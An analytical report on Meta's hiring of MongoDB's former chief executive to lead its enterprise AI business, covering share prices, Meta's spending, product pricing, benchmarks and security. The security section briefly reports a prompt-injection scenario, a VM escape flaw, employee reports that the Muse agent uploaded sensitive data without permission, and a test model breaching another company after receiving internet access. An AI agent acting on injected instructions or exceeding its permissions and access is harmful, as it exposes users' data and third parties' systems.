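MongoDB is less exposed than most because programs written by AI still need somewhere to keep their records, and Atlas customers pay mainly for how much they use. But coding agents could also make it cheaper to move data to a rival's database. MongoDB's shares had been volatile before Desai left. They fell from about $360 just before MongoDB appointed him to about $245 at the start of April 2026, then rose by two-thirds. In that climate, investors could easily read his move from a database company to a seller of AI as a judgment on which business had the better future.

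MongoDB's share-price moves don't measure what Desai is worth to Meta. Much of the $6.3 billion that MongoDB lost in value when he left reflected disruption there, which doesn't benefit a new employer. His arrival had added at most about $2.7 billion, less than half as much, and a change in his ability over 11 months can't explain the gap. His value also depends on the job, and MongoDB needed a chief executive who would stay, whereas Meta needs someone to build a business that barely exists. Meta's own share price doesn't isolate his value either. The shares were down 3% when trading opened on 28 September, according to BFM Bourse's *MongoDB plonge, Meta débauche son CEO*, but Meta is worth so much that even a $6 billion gain from one appointment would be indistinguishable from the day's other movements.

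### MongoDB since Desai left

MongoDB reported its next results on 1 December 2026. Revenue for the quarter to 31 October was $781.7 million, about $21 million above the top of the guidance that Desai had issued and Ittycheria had reaffirmed. The company had forecast a small operating loss but made a profit of $34.1 million, according to EconoTimes' *MongoDB Raises Fiscal 2027 Outlook as Revenue Grows 24%* (2026). It also raised its full-year forecast.

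The shares nevertheless fell more than 9% in late trading, according to *MongoDB beats expectations but its stock tanks on slower growth rate* (Wheatley, 2026). By the next morning they were down 12%. Investors disliked the drop in growth from 30% to 24%. Atlas again grew 29%, so the slowdown came from Enterprise Advanced and other revenue, the uneven part of the business, where growth fell from 36% to 10%. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, said most companies would be delighted with such a quarter.

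The forecast for Atlas was probably more worrying. Management expected Atlas's growth to slow to about 26% in the following quarter (Pawar, 2026, *MongoDB Q3 Fiscal 2027 Earnings*). The forecast may be cautious. A year earlier, management had forecast 27% for the same quarter, and Atlas grew by more than 29% in the quarter after that.

These results are weak evidence of how well MongoDB manages without Desai. He ran the company for about two of the quarter's three months, and customers had signed many of the contracts behind its revenue long before. Some of the products that Ittycheria promoted in December, including MongoDB 9.0 and a service called Atlas Agent Engine, must also have been in development under Desai. MongoDB completed its $164 million purchase of Firebolt, a data-analysis company, in November, after he had left.

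The figures weaken one explanation for Desai's departure, that he had seen bad results coming. Growth slowed, but by less than the company had forecast while he was still there. The shares fell after good results once he had left, but they had fallen in the same way after the last results under him, as Wheatley (2026) reported on 1 September in *MongoDB delivers stellar earnings and revenue beat, but its stock tanks anyway*.

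By 4 December the share price was around $260, according to InTickers' *MongoDB, Inc. (MDB) Stock Analysis*, about 37% below its level on the last trading day before Desai resigned. The effect of his exit on the price cannot be separated from that of slower growth. On 2 December, more than nine weeks after starting its search, the board was still looking for a permanent chief executive, according to EconoTimes' *MongoDB Stock Falls 12% Premarket Despite Earnings Beat and Higher Forecast* (2026). Ittycheria can hold the post in the meantime, but he gave it up a year earlier because he did not want to do it for another five years.

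## What Meta has told investors about selling AI to businesses

Two months before it hired Desai, Meta told investors that it saw "a large enterprise opportunity to sell to businesses" in AI. Zuckerberg said this on 29 July 2026, when he and Susan Li, the finance chief, held a call with analysts about the second-quarter results. In the official transcript, *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), he also describes two other opportunities in AI, which are improving Meta's existing apps and advertising and building personal agents for consumers.

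He included APIs, business agents, possible direct sales of computing capacity, and other services for large customers under that heading. Later in his remarks, he said he expected to grow "a large business serving large customers". That was more specific than his September post, where he mentioned only "businesses and developers".

The figures Meta gives on these calls for a finished quarter are strong evidence, because it must also file them with the stock-market regulator and faces lawsuits and penalties if they are false. Its statements about the future are weaker evidence, because American law largely protects companies whose forecasts turn out wrong, provided they identify them as forecasts and warn of the risks. Chad Heaton, Meta's vice president of finance, gave such a warning at the start of the call, saying that actual results might differ materially. Zuckerberg's remarks therefore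 establish that Meta was planning an enterprise business by July, before Desai had any public connection with it, but not that companies wanted to buy from Meta.

Analysts tried to get more specific answers. Brian Nowak of Morgan Stanley asked which of the new businesses would be the first, in 2026 and 2027, to grow enough to show investors a measurable return. Zuckerberg replied that he was optimistic about all of them. On a second call that afternoon, Shweta Khajuria of Wolfe Research asked Li how much revenue AI for businesses might bring in over the long term, and whether it could grow quickly (Meta, *Second Quarter 2026 Results Follow Up Call*, 2026). Li talked about the product and the advertisers who might use it, but gave no revenue figure.

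### A "somewhat different muscle"

Eric Sheridan of Goldman Sachs asked how much of the enterprise market Meta could reach through its existing go-to-market organisation for advertising, and how much would require a new one.

Zuckerberg divided the market in two. Many businesses already use Meta to find customers, and he thought business agents would extend that relationship. For example, a furniture shop that pays for an ad inviting people to message it on WhatsApp might also pay for an agent that answers their questions and takes their orders. Meta would charge the shop when the agent got results, much as it does for ads. Zuckerberg called this "quite a natural opportunity for us".

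He was less confident about tools for coding, software development and office work. Meta was building these partly because its own staff needed them, and now hoped to sell them to other companies. He called this "a somewhat different muscle than we have historically had" and promised to say more soon about how Meta would build it.

Meta's expenses help explain why it wanted such tools for itself. On the July call, Li listed "third-party AI token costs" among the main reasons that expenses had risen. A token is a piece of text, often shorter than a word, and AI companies commonly charge for each token their models read or write. Meta was evidently paying other companies enough to use their models that Li mentioned it, even in a quarter when total expenses were $42 billion. She did not give a figure or say what staff used the models for. If some of the money went on coding, a tool of Meta's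 own could save the company money before any outside customer bought it.

Meta can learn whether a coding tool works by having its engineers use it, but this reveals little about whether businesses will buy it. The engineers already work on Meta's systems and don't have to persuade a purchasing office or ask their lawyers where the code will go.

Zuckerberg's July answer to Sheridan helps explain why Meta hired Desai, an outsider who had spent most of his career building software for large organisations. If Meta had wanted only to offer chatbots to its advertisers, it could have left the job to the people who already manage those accounts. The answer is better evidence of Meta's reasons than anything Zuckerberg wrote on the day of the hire, because he had no appointment to defend when he described the gap. It doesn't show that he already had Desai in mind, and Desai may not be able to supply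 everything that was missing, since he had run a sales force for only 11 months.

Zuckerberg's two markets overlap. Li said on the second call that large companies could connect Meta Business Agent to their product catalogues, stock records and customer databases. An agent that rents out cars needs data on which cars are free, so someone must connect it to the rental company's booking system and maintain the connection. The company's marketing department may want the agent, but its technology staff will have to approve it. Selling business agents to large customers therefore requires many of the same new skills as selling to the other market, and Meta has put both kinds of product under Desai.

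### Renting out computers or selling AI

Renting out its data centers was a simpler way for Meta to earn money from them. In July Zuckerberg said other companies had made many offers for Meta's computing capacity at "a significant premium over what we paid for it". Tenants would run their own programs on the machines, so Meta would need little more than a contract and a reliable electricity supply.

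Zuckerberg preferred to run Meta's own models on the machines and charge customers for the results, which he called "selling intelligence". He expected this to bring "a significantly higher margin", meaning Meta would keep more of each dollar of revenue as profit.

An invented example shows how that could happen. Suppose a server costs Meta $100,000 a year, including electricity, space and a share of its purchase price. Another company would pay Meta $150,000 a year to rent it. Meta could instead run a model on it and charge customers by the token. If customers kept the server busy all year, they would pay $400,000, but Meta would also need to spend $60,000 on sales and support. The table shows the result if customers use 75% or 40% of the server's capacity.

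| Invented figures, per server per year | Rented out | AI service, 75% used | AI service, 40% used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $150,000 | $300,000 | $160,000 |
| Cost of the server | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Sales and support | none | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Profit before the cost of training the model | $50,000 | $140,000 | $0 |
| Margin | 33% | 47% | 0% |

The AI service has to sell just over half of the server's capacity to earn as much as the rent. It earns nearly three times the rent if it has plenty of customers but nothing if it has few, whereas a tenant would have paid for the whole year even if the machine stood idle. Zuckerberg's argument about margins is sound if Meta can find enough customers, which he later hired Desai to do.

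The argument also depends on how high the rent is. Zuckerberg had spoken only of a premium, but on the second call Li said the offers were "at multiples of what we paid for it". If a tenant paid three times the server's annual cost, Meta would make $200,000 a year from renting it, more than from the busy AI service in the example. Neither executive said who had made the offers or how long the contracts would run, so outsiders can't tell which description was more accurate.

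Doug Anmuth of JP Morgan asked why Meta was considering selling computing capacity while also buying it from other companies. Zuckerberg said there was nowhere near enough compute to meet demand. He thought it would be "foolish" to sell all of it for a short-term profit when Meta could build more valuable services on top of it. On the second call, Li said Meta's own training and products came first, and after that she saw many opportunities to sell intelligence. Meta was still evaluating sales of plain compute and had no timetable for them.

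By September, Meta had dropped direct sales of computing capacity from its plan for the first four Meta Enterprise Platform products, although Zuckerberg had left room to add them later. This fits the preference he had expressed in July. It also makes Desai's job harder, because he has to sell finished products in a market with many sellers, while companies were already asking to rent Meta's machines.

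Li's order of priority also matters to Desai's customers. A bank that builds its customer service on the Muse API will want assurance that Meta won't slow the service down when its consumer apps are busy. Zuckerberg's long-term idea for allocating capacity may not reassure the bank. He said he expected Meta to charge for results in more of its products, as it does in advertising, and that this would eventually allow "an efficient auction over our compute". An auction would give scarce capacity to whichever customer or product could earn Meta the most at that moment. Advertisers are used to prices that change all day, but a technology department with an annual budget usually wants a fixed price and a guaranteed level of service.

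### What Meta is spending

Li told investors in July that staying flexible about selling agents, API access or compute would help Meta fund its data center construction more efficiently. That construction had already used nearly all the cash from Meta's advertising business.

The figures in the table come from the July call, Meta's third-quarter results and Gerut (2026), *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*. Free cash flow is cash from operations minus capital expenditure, so adding the free cash flow and capital expenditure lines gives the cash from operations.

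| | Q3 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $51.2 billion | $60.8 billion | $64.6 billion |
| Cash from operations | $30.0 billion | $31.9 billion | $32.8 billion |
| Capital expenditure | $19.4 billion | $31.1 billion | $34.9 billion |
| Free cash flow | $10.6 billion | $0.8 billion | −$2.1 billion |

Meta had free cash flow of $784 million in the second quarter of 2026, after capital expenditure of about $31 billion. In the third quarter its free cash flow was negative for the first time since 2012, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界's *自由现金流转负，Meta仍继续押注AI，市场为何没有选择抛售？* (2026).

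Capital expenditure caused the shortfall. It rose 80% in a year, while revenue rose 26% and cash from operations about 9%. Meta also took a $9.9 billion charge in the third quarter for a settlement with state attorneys general over the safety of young users. The charge cut reported profit, but Meta is to pay the settlement over a decade, so it probably explains little of the change in cash.

Before its July results, Meta expected capital expenditure of $125 billion to $145 billion in 2026. It raised the lower figure to $130 billion in July and to $135 billion in October, and kept the upper figure at $145 billion.

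Meta still made an operating profit of $13.0 billion in the third quarter, or $22.9 billion without the settlement. Its profit and cash flow differ so much because a server bought in September reduces cash at once, while the accounts spread its cost over the years in which Meta expects to use it. Much of the cost of the 2026 building program will therefore reduce profits in later years, and Meta will need more revenue by then to cover it.

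Meta has already begun to seek outside funding. The day before the July call, it announced a venture with the investment company BlackRock to develop a one-gigawatt data center in El Paso, Texas. At the end of June, Meta held $90.3 billion in cash and marketable securities, $6.6 billion more than its debt. Three months later, it held $82.4 billion, slightly less than its debt.

In October Meta announced a new class of non-voting shares, which would let it raise money without reducing Zuckerberg's control. The stated purposes include funding the AI build-out, paying staff and making acquisitions. In a filing to shareholders, Meta said it might need to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Negative $2.12 Billion Free Cash Flow as AI Spending Rises* (2026). Meta therefore has good reason to show investors several ways it might earn the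 money back, and to talk about its enterprise business long before it has results to report, even if the plan is sincere.

### What Zuckerberg and Li said in October

On 21 October, in Meta's first results call after the hire, Zuckerberg explained why the company had launched the enterprise platform that Desai leads. He argued that training a model is a large fixed cost, and that once Meta has a leading model, it should take on as much high-margin "inference" (the work a trained model does to answer each request) as it can. 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026) contains an abridged, AI-assisted Chinese translation of his remarks, so his exact wording is uncertain, but the argument is clear.

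Volume matters because it spreads the cost of training the model over more servers. Suppose, in the invented example, that training cost $1 billion. If Meta sold the use of the model on 10,000 servers, each server's share would be $100,000, and the profit from a busy server would fall from $140,000 to $40,000, less than the rent. With 50,000 servers, each share would be only $20,000, and the profit would be $120,000. Meta needs the models for its own apps anyway, so it would pay for most of the training even if Desai sold nothing, and sales to outside customers would help cover that cost.

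This reasoning holds only while the models are good enough to sell. Companies can often switch to a better coding agent, so Meta would have to keep paying for new models to keep its customers. Training is a fixed cost for any one model, but it recurs with each new one.

Desai will also have to compete for computing capacity with Muse, Meta's consumer agent. According to 东方财富网's summary of the call, Muse uses so much compute that Meta had not yet launched it worldwide. Most people use it free. Zuckerberg said he expected Muse to use compute at least ten times more efficiently within a year. That could free capacity for paying businesses, unless the number of Muse users grows just as fast. It may well grow that fast, since Zuckerberg wants Muse to serve billions of people.

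Zuckerberg did not forecast revenue from the enterprise business. He said it was hard to predict how fast it would grow, but that Meta had several ways to make money from its models and at least some would probably do better than expected. That prediction would be hard to prove wrong because he didn't say which ones. 东方财富网's summary says that AI businesses might begin to add revenue in 2027, with large-scale sales taking longer. It doesn't attribute the date to either executive, so it shouldn't count as a Meta forecast.

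Li expressed a "hope" that the business would become a new source of recurring revenue, according to Estrada. That is cautious wording for a finance chief, and it is more informative than Zuckerberg's "next major pillar" because she had less reason to promote the launch and would be accountable for the financial results.

She was bolder about the competition. "We really don't believe that traditional enterprise companies have this locked down," she said, noting that some of the leading sellers had not existed a few years earlier. She added that those sellers had invested heavily in building models, as Meta had. Anthropic's history partly supports her view. Former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021, and it became one of the leading sellers of AI to businesses without decades of customer relationships. But Anthropic and OpenAI are now established sellers, so Meta has to win customers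 from them as well as from older software companies. Both AI companies have also spent years selling models to developers, while Meta's paid API was new in the summer of 2026.

### How much the business could matter

Meta doesn't report revenue for Meta Enterprise Platform. The closest figure it reports is its apps' revenue from sources other than advertising, mainly paid messaging on WhatsApp and subscriptions. It reached $1 billion in a quarter for the first time in the second quarter of 2026, up 73% from a year earlier. In the third quarter it was $1.1 billion, up 59%. Even if all of that counted as enterprise revenue, it would equal about 3% of the quarter's capital expenditure.

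ServiceNow had annual revenue of about $10.5 billion when Desai left, after seven and a half years of fast growth. Building a business of that size at Meta would be a great success, but its annual revenue would be less than a third of what Meta spent on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026. Meta's total revenue that quarter, nearly all of it from advertising, was $13.4 billion higher than a year earlier.

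Desai's business is therefore unlikely to pay for the data centers within the next few years, so advertising will have to cover most of the cost. The enterprise business could still be worth having. ServiceNow became one of the world's largest software companies on that revenue, and sales to businesses would make Meta a little less dependent on advertising.

### Favourable and sceptical readings

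Investors who approve of Meta's spending mostly point to advertising. David Wagner of Aptus Capital Advisors, an investment firm, took the third quarter's fast revenue growth as a sign that AI was materially improving Meta's existing business, 金融界 reported. Zuckerberg made the same case in July, when he said Meta's advertising revenue was growing faster in dollars than that of any other company that reports it. Meta's accounts confirm the growth but can't show how much of it came from AI, because a stronger economy also raised advertising prices, as Li acknowledged.

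Others doubted that the returns would keep up with the spending. After the July results, Adams (2026) wrote in *Meta touts industry-leading ad revenue growth, but AI unease rises* that "not everyone is convinced" by Zuckerberg's claim that the investments were paying off. Before the October results, according to Gerut, Melissa Otto of S&P Global wrote that investors still wanted to know how the spending would turn into returns for shareholders. Analysts then expected Meta to spend about $140 billion on capital expenditures in 2026, almost double the 2025 figure. Otto put the technology industry's total at $790 billion for 2026 and expected $1.2 trillion in 2027.

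Meta's shares rose more than 5% in late trading on 21 October, when investors saw the revenue figures, but fell on Thursday, the day after Li and Zuckerberg made their case for the enterprise business. Phillips (2026), who saw growing wariness about spending on data centers, wrote in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* that Meta "got smacked around" in the market. Li and Zuckerberg evidently did not settle investors' doubts, although the price reflects much else, including a New Mexico judge's order on the day of the results that Meta pay $25 billion in penalties over an old privacy scandal.

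A more pointed suspicion is that Meta is building more capacity than it can use and needs outside customers to fill it. Michael Nathanson of the research firm MoffettNathanson came close to raising it in July when he asked Li whether companies would overbuild and what advantage Meta would have in a field more crowded than social media. Li replied that Meta was short of compute and expected to remain so for the foreseeable future. The advantage she cited was cheaper computing, through chips suited to each task and lower energy costs. Low costs would help Desai set competitive prices but would not by themselves persuade a large company to trust Meta with its software.

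Meta's purchases support Li's answer for 2026, since a company with idle machines would have little reason to rent so many from others. Li said that Meta was confident it would use the capacity it was building for 2026 and 2027, but less sure about 2028 onwards. Meta was therefore preparing sites and networks and leaving decisions about servers until later. By 2028 Desai will have had more than a year to find customers, and their orders could help Meta decide how many servers to buy.

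## The products Desai is to sell

Meta launched all four of Desai's first products between June and September 2026, before it hired him, and it charges for each in a different way. An invented retailer, Larkfield, will illustrate the differences. Larkfield sells camping equipment through 30 shops and a website, answers customers on WhatsApp and employs six programmers.

### Meta Business Agent

If a customer messages Larkfield to ask for a tent that fits two adults and a dog, Meta Business Agent can search Larkfield's products, recommend two tents and answer a question about rain. It can also take the order, book an appointment or pass the conversation to staff, according to Rallies' *Meta Launches Global AI Business Agent with 1M Pilots and Enterprise Pricing*.

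Meta's *Conversations 2026* (2026), a launch post from a June event in London, describes two ways to install the agent. A small shop can set it up in minutes. A bigger company can use the Meta Business Agent Platform to build a customized agent and connect it to its own systems. The platform works with hundreds of outside services, such as Shopify, which runs online shops, and Zendesk, which manages customer support, according to The Star's *Meta enters enterprise AI race with new business agent* (2026). Larkfield would need the platform for the agent to check which shops had the tent in stock.

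Devdiscourse's *Meta Platforms Targets Enterprise AI Market With New Business Agent* reported that Meta made the basic agent free at first and planned to add paid options later. Companies on the platform pay based on usage.

More than a million businesses installed the agent in pilots in India, Mexico and Brazil, and by July 2026 Meta was serving over 1 million businesses a week with it. The weekly figure is more useful because it leaves out owners who installed the agent and then ignored it. It is still well under 1% of the hundreds of millions of businesses that Desai says Meta serves. It is also weak evidence of willingness to pay, since most of these businesses were probably using the free version.

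### Muse Code

Larkfield's stock system is 15 years old, and no outside program can query it. A Larkfield programmer could use Muse Code to build the missing connection. Meta launched this coding agent in beta on 5 August 2026 to compete with OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, according to MacRumors' *Meta's New Mac Coding Agent Costs Up to 20x Less* (2026). Muse Code runs in a terminal, a window where programmers type commands.

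The programmer describes the job, and Muse Code reads the existing code, draws up a plan and divides the work among several subagents. One might write the stock query, another the reply to Business Agent, and another the tests. Each can work in a separate copy of the code, so they don't overwrite one another's changes. Muse Code then combines the pieces and checks that they work. Deutscher reports that dividing the job speeds it up considerably. It may also raise the cost, because each subagent has to read some of the same code.

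In August, Muse Code had no price of its own. *Meta Muse Code pricing* (Nugraha, 2026) found only charges for the tokens that the underlying model reads and writes. Meta has since taken the product out of beta and introduced new plans. Since 12 October, Muse Code subscribers have had access to Muse Wonder Full, Meta's most capable model, which other developers can't buy through the API.

Meta does not appear to have published how many people use Muse Code. Programmers can easily compare it with the two better-known products by giving all three the same task.

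### The Muse API

The Muse API, as Zuckerberg calls it, is listed on Meta's developer site as the Meta Model API. Meta opened it to American developers in a "public preview" on 8 July 2026 and has since extended it to other countries. The models accept text, images, video and documents.

The API accepts requests in the formats that OpenAI and Anthropic use. *Build with Muse Spark, now available on Meta Model API* (de Paola, Treacy and Walters, 2026) calls switching to it "a two-line change", and customers can presumably switch away just as easily.

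Larkfield might use the API to sort 20,000 customer emails a month and draft replies. Suppose each email takes 1,000 tokens of input and 500 of output, including the model's reasoning, which Meta charges for even though it isn't part of the reply. The Spark prices below come from LiteLLM's *Day 0 support*, a guide for developers, and the Wonder prices come from SnipVote's *Meta releases its first frontier model, Muse Wonder* (2026).

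| Model and tier | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Larkfield's monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3, Contributor | $0.10 | $0.20 | $4.00 |
| Muse Spark 1.3, Standard | $1.25 | $4.25 | $67.50 |
| Muse Wonder | $4.00 | $20.00 | $280.00 |

The Contributor tier is cheap because its customers allow Meta to train future models on what they send and receive, whereas Meta doesn't train on Standard customers' data, according to *Models*, a page of Meta's API documentation. Larkfield's emails contain names, addresses and complaints, so it should pay the extra $63.50 for Standard. The Contributor tier, which allows only 100 requests a minute compared with Standard's 3,000, makes more sense for a programmer testing an idea with invented emails.

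Spark is competitively priced. When Meta released version 1.2 in August, the programmer Simon Willison noted that its Standard price was close to Gemini 3.6 Flash's. Google charged $1.50 for input and $7.50 for output for that model. Wonder costs more than three times as much as Spark for input and nearly five times as much for output. According to SnipVote, Wonder's pricing is in line with that of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, so Meta's best API model has no obvious price advantage.

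Larkfield would spend $810 a year on Spark at the Standard rate. Meta would need more than 1.2 million customers like Larkfield to earn $1 billion a year, so it will depend on much heavier users, such as software companies whose coding agents read thousands of lines at every step.

Three companies of roughly this kind endorsed Spark at the API's launch. De Paola and colleagues quote executives from Replit and Cline, which make programming tools, and from Box, which stores and manages companies' documents. Box's endorsement is the most relevant to Desai, because it tested Spark on its own set of enterprise tasks and found it competitive with the leading models. But Meta chose the quotations, and none of the executives said how much their companies were spending. Meta does not appear to have named a customer for Meta Enterprise Platform since launching the business in September.

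### The Muse agent

Meta launched Muse, its personal AI agent, on 8 September 2026. Sheasha's *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (2026), a Meta post of that date, begins "Today we launched Muse", and Axios reported the announcement the same day in *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Some accounts date the launch to August, perhaps because their writers confused Muse with Muse Code.

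Larkfield's head buyer could ask Muse to arrange a trip to a trade fair and get quotes from three sleeping bag makers. Muse works on its own virtual machine (VM), a computer simulated in software in Meta's data centers. It opens a browser there, looks for flights and fills in the makers' enquiry forms, and it keeps working after the buyer closes the app. It asks permission before sending an email or buying a ticket. It can pay with a number that works only once, so the airline never sees the real card number.

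Meta has been testing human callers behind Muse, according to a Reuters report that Dina cites, so some errands may involve people. An employer would want to know how much of a confidential request those callers can see.

Muse is free for ordinary use. Meta also sells a Power plan for $20 a month and a Maximum plan for $100, but expects most people to stay on the free version, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop*. If Larkfield bought Power plans for its 30 shop managers, it would pay $7,200 a year, far more than for sorting its emails. But these would be personal subscriptions, and each manager would control their own.

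Muse grew quickly, reaching more than 10 million accounts in the United States and Canada by October, about six weeks after its launch. That total doesn't show how many people still used Muse a week after signing up, or how many paid. If 2% of them bought the $20-a-month plan, Meta would earn about $48 million a year, less than a tenth of a percent of its advertising revenue in a single quarter. Muse's popularity with consumers also doesn't prove that employers want it, though staff who already like it may ask for it at work.

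### One customer, four purchases

Some of Larkfield's purchases would overlap. The connection its programmer built with Muse Code would let Business Agent check the stock. Muse Code runs on the same family of models that Meta sells through the API, and Meta said in October that Muse would soon use Wonder too.

Larkfield would buy the products separately, paying for Business Agent and the API by use and for Muse by monthly subscription for each person. Its customer-service manager would probably choose Business Agent, and its head of technology Muse Code and the API. Desai could make the products more attractive to large companies by offering them under one contract, with one bill and one set of permissions. Meta had announced no such package when it launched the business.

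### How the models compare with rivals

Meta has replaced its main model about once a month. It put Spark 1.1 on the API in July, followed by 1.2 in August, 1.3 on 2 September and Wonder on 12 October. The table gives the main test results since September.

| Test | Who ran it | Meta's model | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench (office work), September | Not named by Deutscher | Spark 1.3, ahead | GPT-5.6 Sol, behind |
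| Tau3-Bench Banking (customer service), September | Artificial Analysis | Spark 1.3, 52% | Qwen3.8 Max and Grok 4.6, 51%; Claude Fable 5.1, 47% |
| Intelligence Index (many kinds of task), October | Artificial Analysis | Wonder Full, 56 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58; Claude Sonnet 5.5, 56; GPT-6 Astra, 53 |

Deutscher reports that Spark 1.3 also beat GPT-5.6 Sol on five coding tests. These results and the AutomationBench score most likely came from Meta, which was launching the model and could choose which tests to publish.

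Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, is a better source. It ranked Spark 1.3 first on the banking test, where the previous version had scored 35%. This is encouraging for Business Agent, which does similar work, although Meta may not run it on the same model. But Spark 1.3 still failed almost half the tasks, so a bank could not leave such a system unsupervised.

The October result is the strongest evidence that Meta has caught up with the leading companies, at least for a time. Chen (2026), in *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*, reports that only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher than Wonder Full. However, Wonder Full is available only to Muse Code subscribers. A bank building its own program on the API would get the ordinary Wonder, so the score of 56 doesn't apply to the model it would be buying. Rivals have also released newer models since.

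Spark's standing fell quickly. Artificial Analysis' later assessment, *Muse Spark 1.3*, gave the model 37 points on the firm's index, against a median of 44 for comparable models. It also found Spark slower than average and very wordy, which adds to the bill when customers pay by the token. Spark was still well priced for what it could do, and Larkfield doesn't need a frontier model for a task as simple as recognising a complaint about a tent pole.

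Frequent releases can be a burden for large customers. A bank may spend weeks testing a model before letting it answer its customers' questions, and would have to repeat some of that work for each new version. Meta has eased the problem by keeping older models on sale. On 6 October it still offered Spark 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 at the same Standard price, according to eesel AI's *Meta Muse Spark 1.1 pricing* (2026).

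### Readiness for large organisations

Business Agent is the closest of the four to an ordinary enterprise product. Meta told reporters in June that its platform gives larger companies suitable controls, limits on what the agent may do, and ways to measure its work. Meta had also formed a team called Enterprise Solutions, which would send engineers to customers' offices to write custom code and help customers deal with internal disagreements about AI. Meta therefore had the beginnings of a support organisation almost four months before it hired Desai.

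Muse is much further from meeting Larkfield's needs. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes careful controls for the individual user. The buyer at Larkfield can decide whether Muse may only read her email or also send it, and she can see a complete record of what Muse has done and plans to do. Larkfield's security manager would want to set those permissions for all staff and inspect the records centrally, but the launch post describes no such controls for employers.

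Meta also handles data differently for the two products. It doesn't train on Standard API customers' data, but it does train on Muse users' conversations unless they opt out. An employee who overlooks that setting could give Meta a supplier's confidential prices. However, Meta promises to keep Muse conversations out of its advertising systems, which should reassure a retailer that competes with other Meta advertisers.

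Programmers can sign up for the API without talking to a salesperson, but large organisations usually need more than easy access. In September, Meta was still calling the service a public preview, a label software companies generally use for products that may change and often lack firm guarantees of reliability. A bank will also ask for a SOC 2 report, an outside auditor's assessment of how a supplier protects customers' data. LLM Gateway's *Meta Contributor API*, a reseller's product page, lists no such report for the Contributor tier, but this is weak evidence about the Standard tier, which a bank would use.

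Many large companies prefer to buy AI through a cloud provider they already use, such as Amazon or Microsoft, because their lawyers have approved the contract and the charges go on an existing bill. On its developer site, Meta offers access through one outside service, OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies' models. OpenRouter is convenient for developers, but it doesn't replace an agreement with a major cloud provider.

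### Security problems and Meta's replies

The published design of Muse supports Desai's claim that Meta built in security from the start. Sheasha, an engineer and vice president at Meta, writes that the company assumed attackers would try to control the agent through the material it reads. In an attack known as prompt injection, a supplier's email might contain hidden instructions for Muse to forward Larkfield's price list. Meta limits the damage by keeping the user's real passwords from Muse. A separate program, the Sentinel, must also approve anything Muse sends to the internet. Meta offers outside researchers up to $300,000 for reporting flaws, including up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user.

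Testing exposed a flaw in the design. Just before the launch, Meta rushed to fix a "VM escape" that could have let a Muse user break out of a virtual machine and reach sensitive internal databases at the company, according to Koebler (2026), in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*. The flaw was serious because Meta relies on those machines to keep users apart from one another and from its own systems. Meta fixed it in time, but a security manager might wonder how thoroughly the company tested the rest of the design before the launch.

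Meta employees testing Muse also said it had uploaded sensitive information without permission, according to NDTV, which cited internal posts seen by Reuters. Meta had not commented at the time. If the employees' reports are accurate, Muse failed to ask for permission when it was supposed to. The reports don't show how often this happened or whether Meta fixed it before the launch that week.

In a separate incident, a Meta model in testing breached another company after a contractor gave it internet access, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told Axios that the company had not needed to pause any work over safety but had "meaningfully increased" its safety spending. Desai's competitors OpenAI and Anthropic have also had incidents, so this one doesn't set Meta apart from them.

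### Muse Confidential VM

Meta plans to encrypt the user's whole virtual machine in Muse Confidential VM, including the conversations, with a key only the user holds, so that its own engineers cannot read the contents.

This is harder than encrypting a stored file because a program normally has to decrypt data before it can work on them, and whoever controls the computer could then in principle read them. One solution is a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that hides its contents from the computer's owner. Before sending data, the user's device requests a signed record of the software the processor is running. If someone has altered the software to copy out conversations, the record won't match the approved version and the device can refuse to connect.

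Meta already uses this technology in WhatsApp's Private Inference, which can summarise encrypted messages. The security firm Trail of Bits audited that system before its launch and found several flaws that undermined its privacy. Meta patched them all and the findings are public, which counts in the company's favour. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) warns that any input missing from the signed record could become a way in for attackers. The audit also suggests that customers should wait for a similar audit of Confidential VM before trusting it. Deutscher reports that Meta plans a "continuous audit" through which users could verify the technology.

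In September 2026, Meta promised Confidential VM for "later this year", but does not appear to have released it by early December. When it does, businesses will need to know where the model runs, because in the version of Muse that Meta launched, the virtual machine sends limited data elsewhere for the model to process. Encrypting the virtual machine would not protect that data during processing unless Meta also protected the model's servers.

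If the buyer at Larkfield held the only copy of the key and then left the company, Larkfield couldn't recover her correspondence with suppliers, even if a court asked for it. Meta described the feature for individual users, so Desai would probably need to offer employers a version in which they control the key.

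## How the post compares with earlier Meta efforts and rivals' hires

Meta had tried several times to sell to organisations before it hired Desai, but none of those efforts had a leader of his rank. How much his rank matters depends on who else holds it and what they control.

### Who reports to Zuckerberg

Direct access to the chief executive is most useful when two parts of a company compete for the same resource, such as computing power. Desai can make his customers' case to Zuckerberg, while a vice president might first have to persuade a superior to make it.

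Desai is one of many executives who report to Zuckerberg. Susan Li, Chris Cox, Andrew Bosworth and the chief operating officer, Javier Olivan, are generally understood to do so too, although Meta's public list of executives gives only titles. Early in 2026 Zuckerberg added two more direct reports, Santosh Janardhan and Daniel Gross, whom he had just made co-heads of Meta Compute, the company's data center expansion program. The Information's *How Meta Is Reshaping Its Organization for an AI Computing Blitz* took the change as a sign of the program's importance.

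About ten months later, Janardhan stepped down. *Meta's Indian American infrastructure chief Santosh Janardhan to step down* (Quasim, 2026) reports that Dave Brown, who had joined Meta earlier in the year from Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, is taking over his duties. Meta kept raising its spending on data centers throughout. An executive who reports directly to Zuckerberg is therefore probably working on something he considers urgent, but may not stay long.

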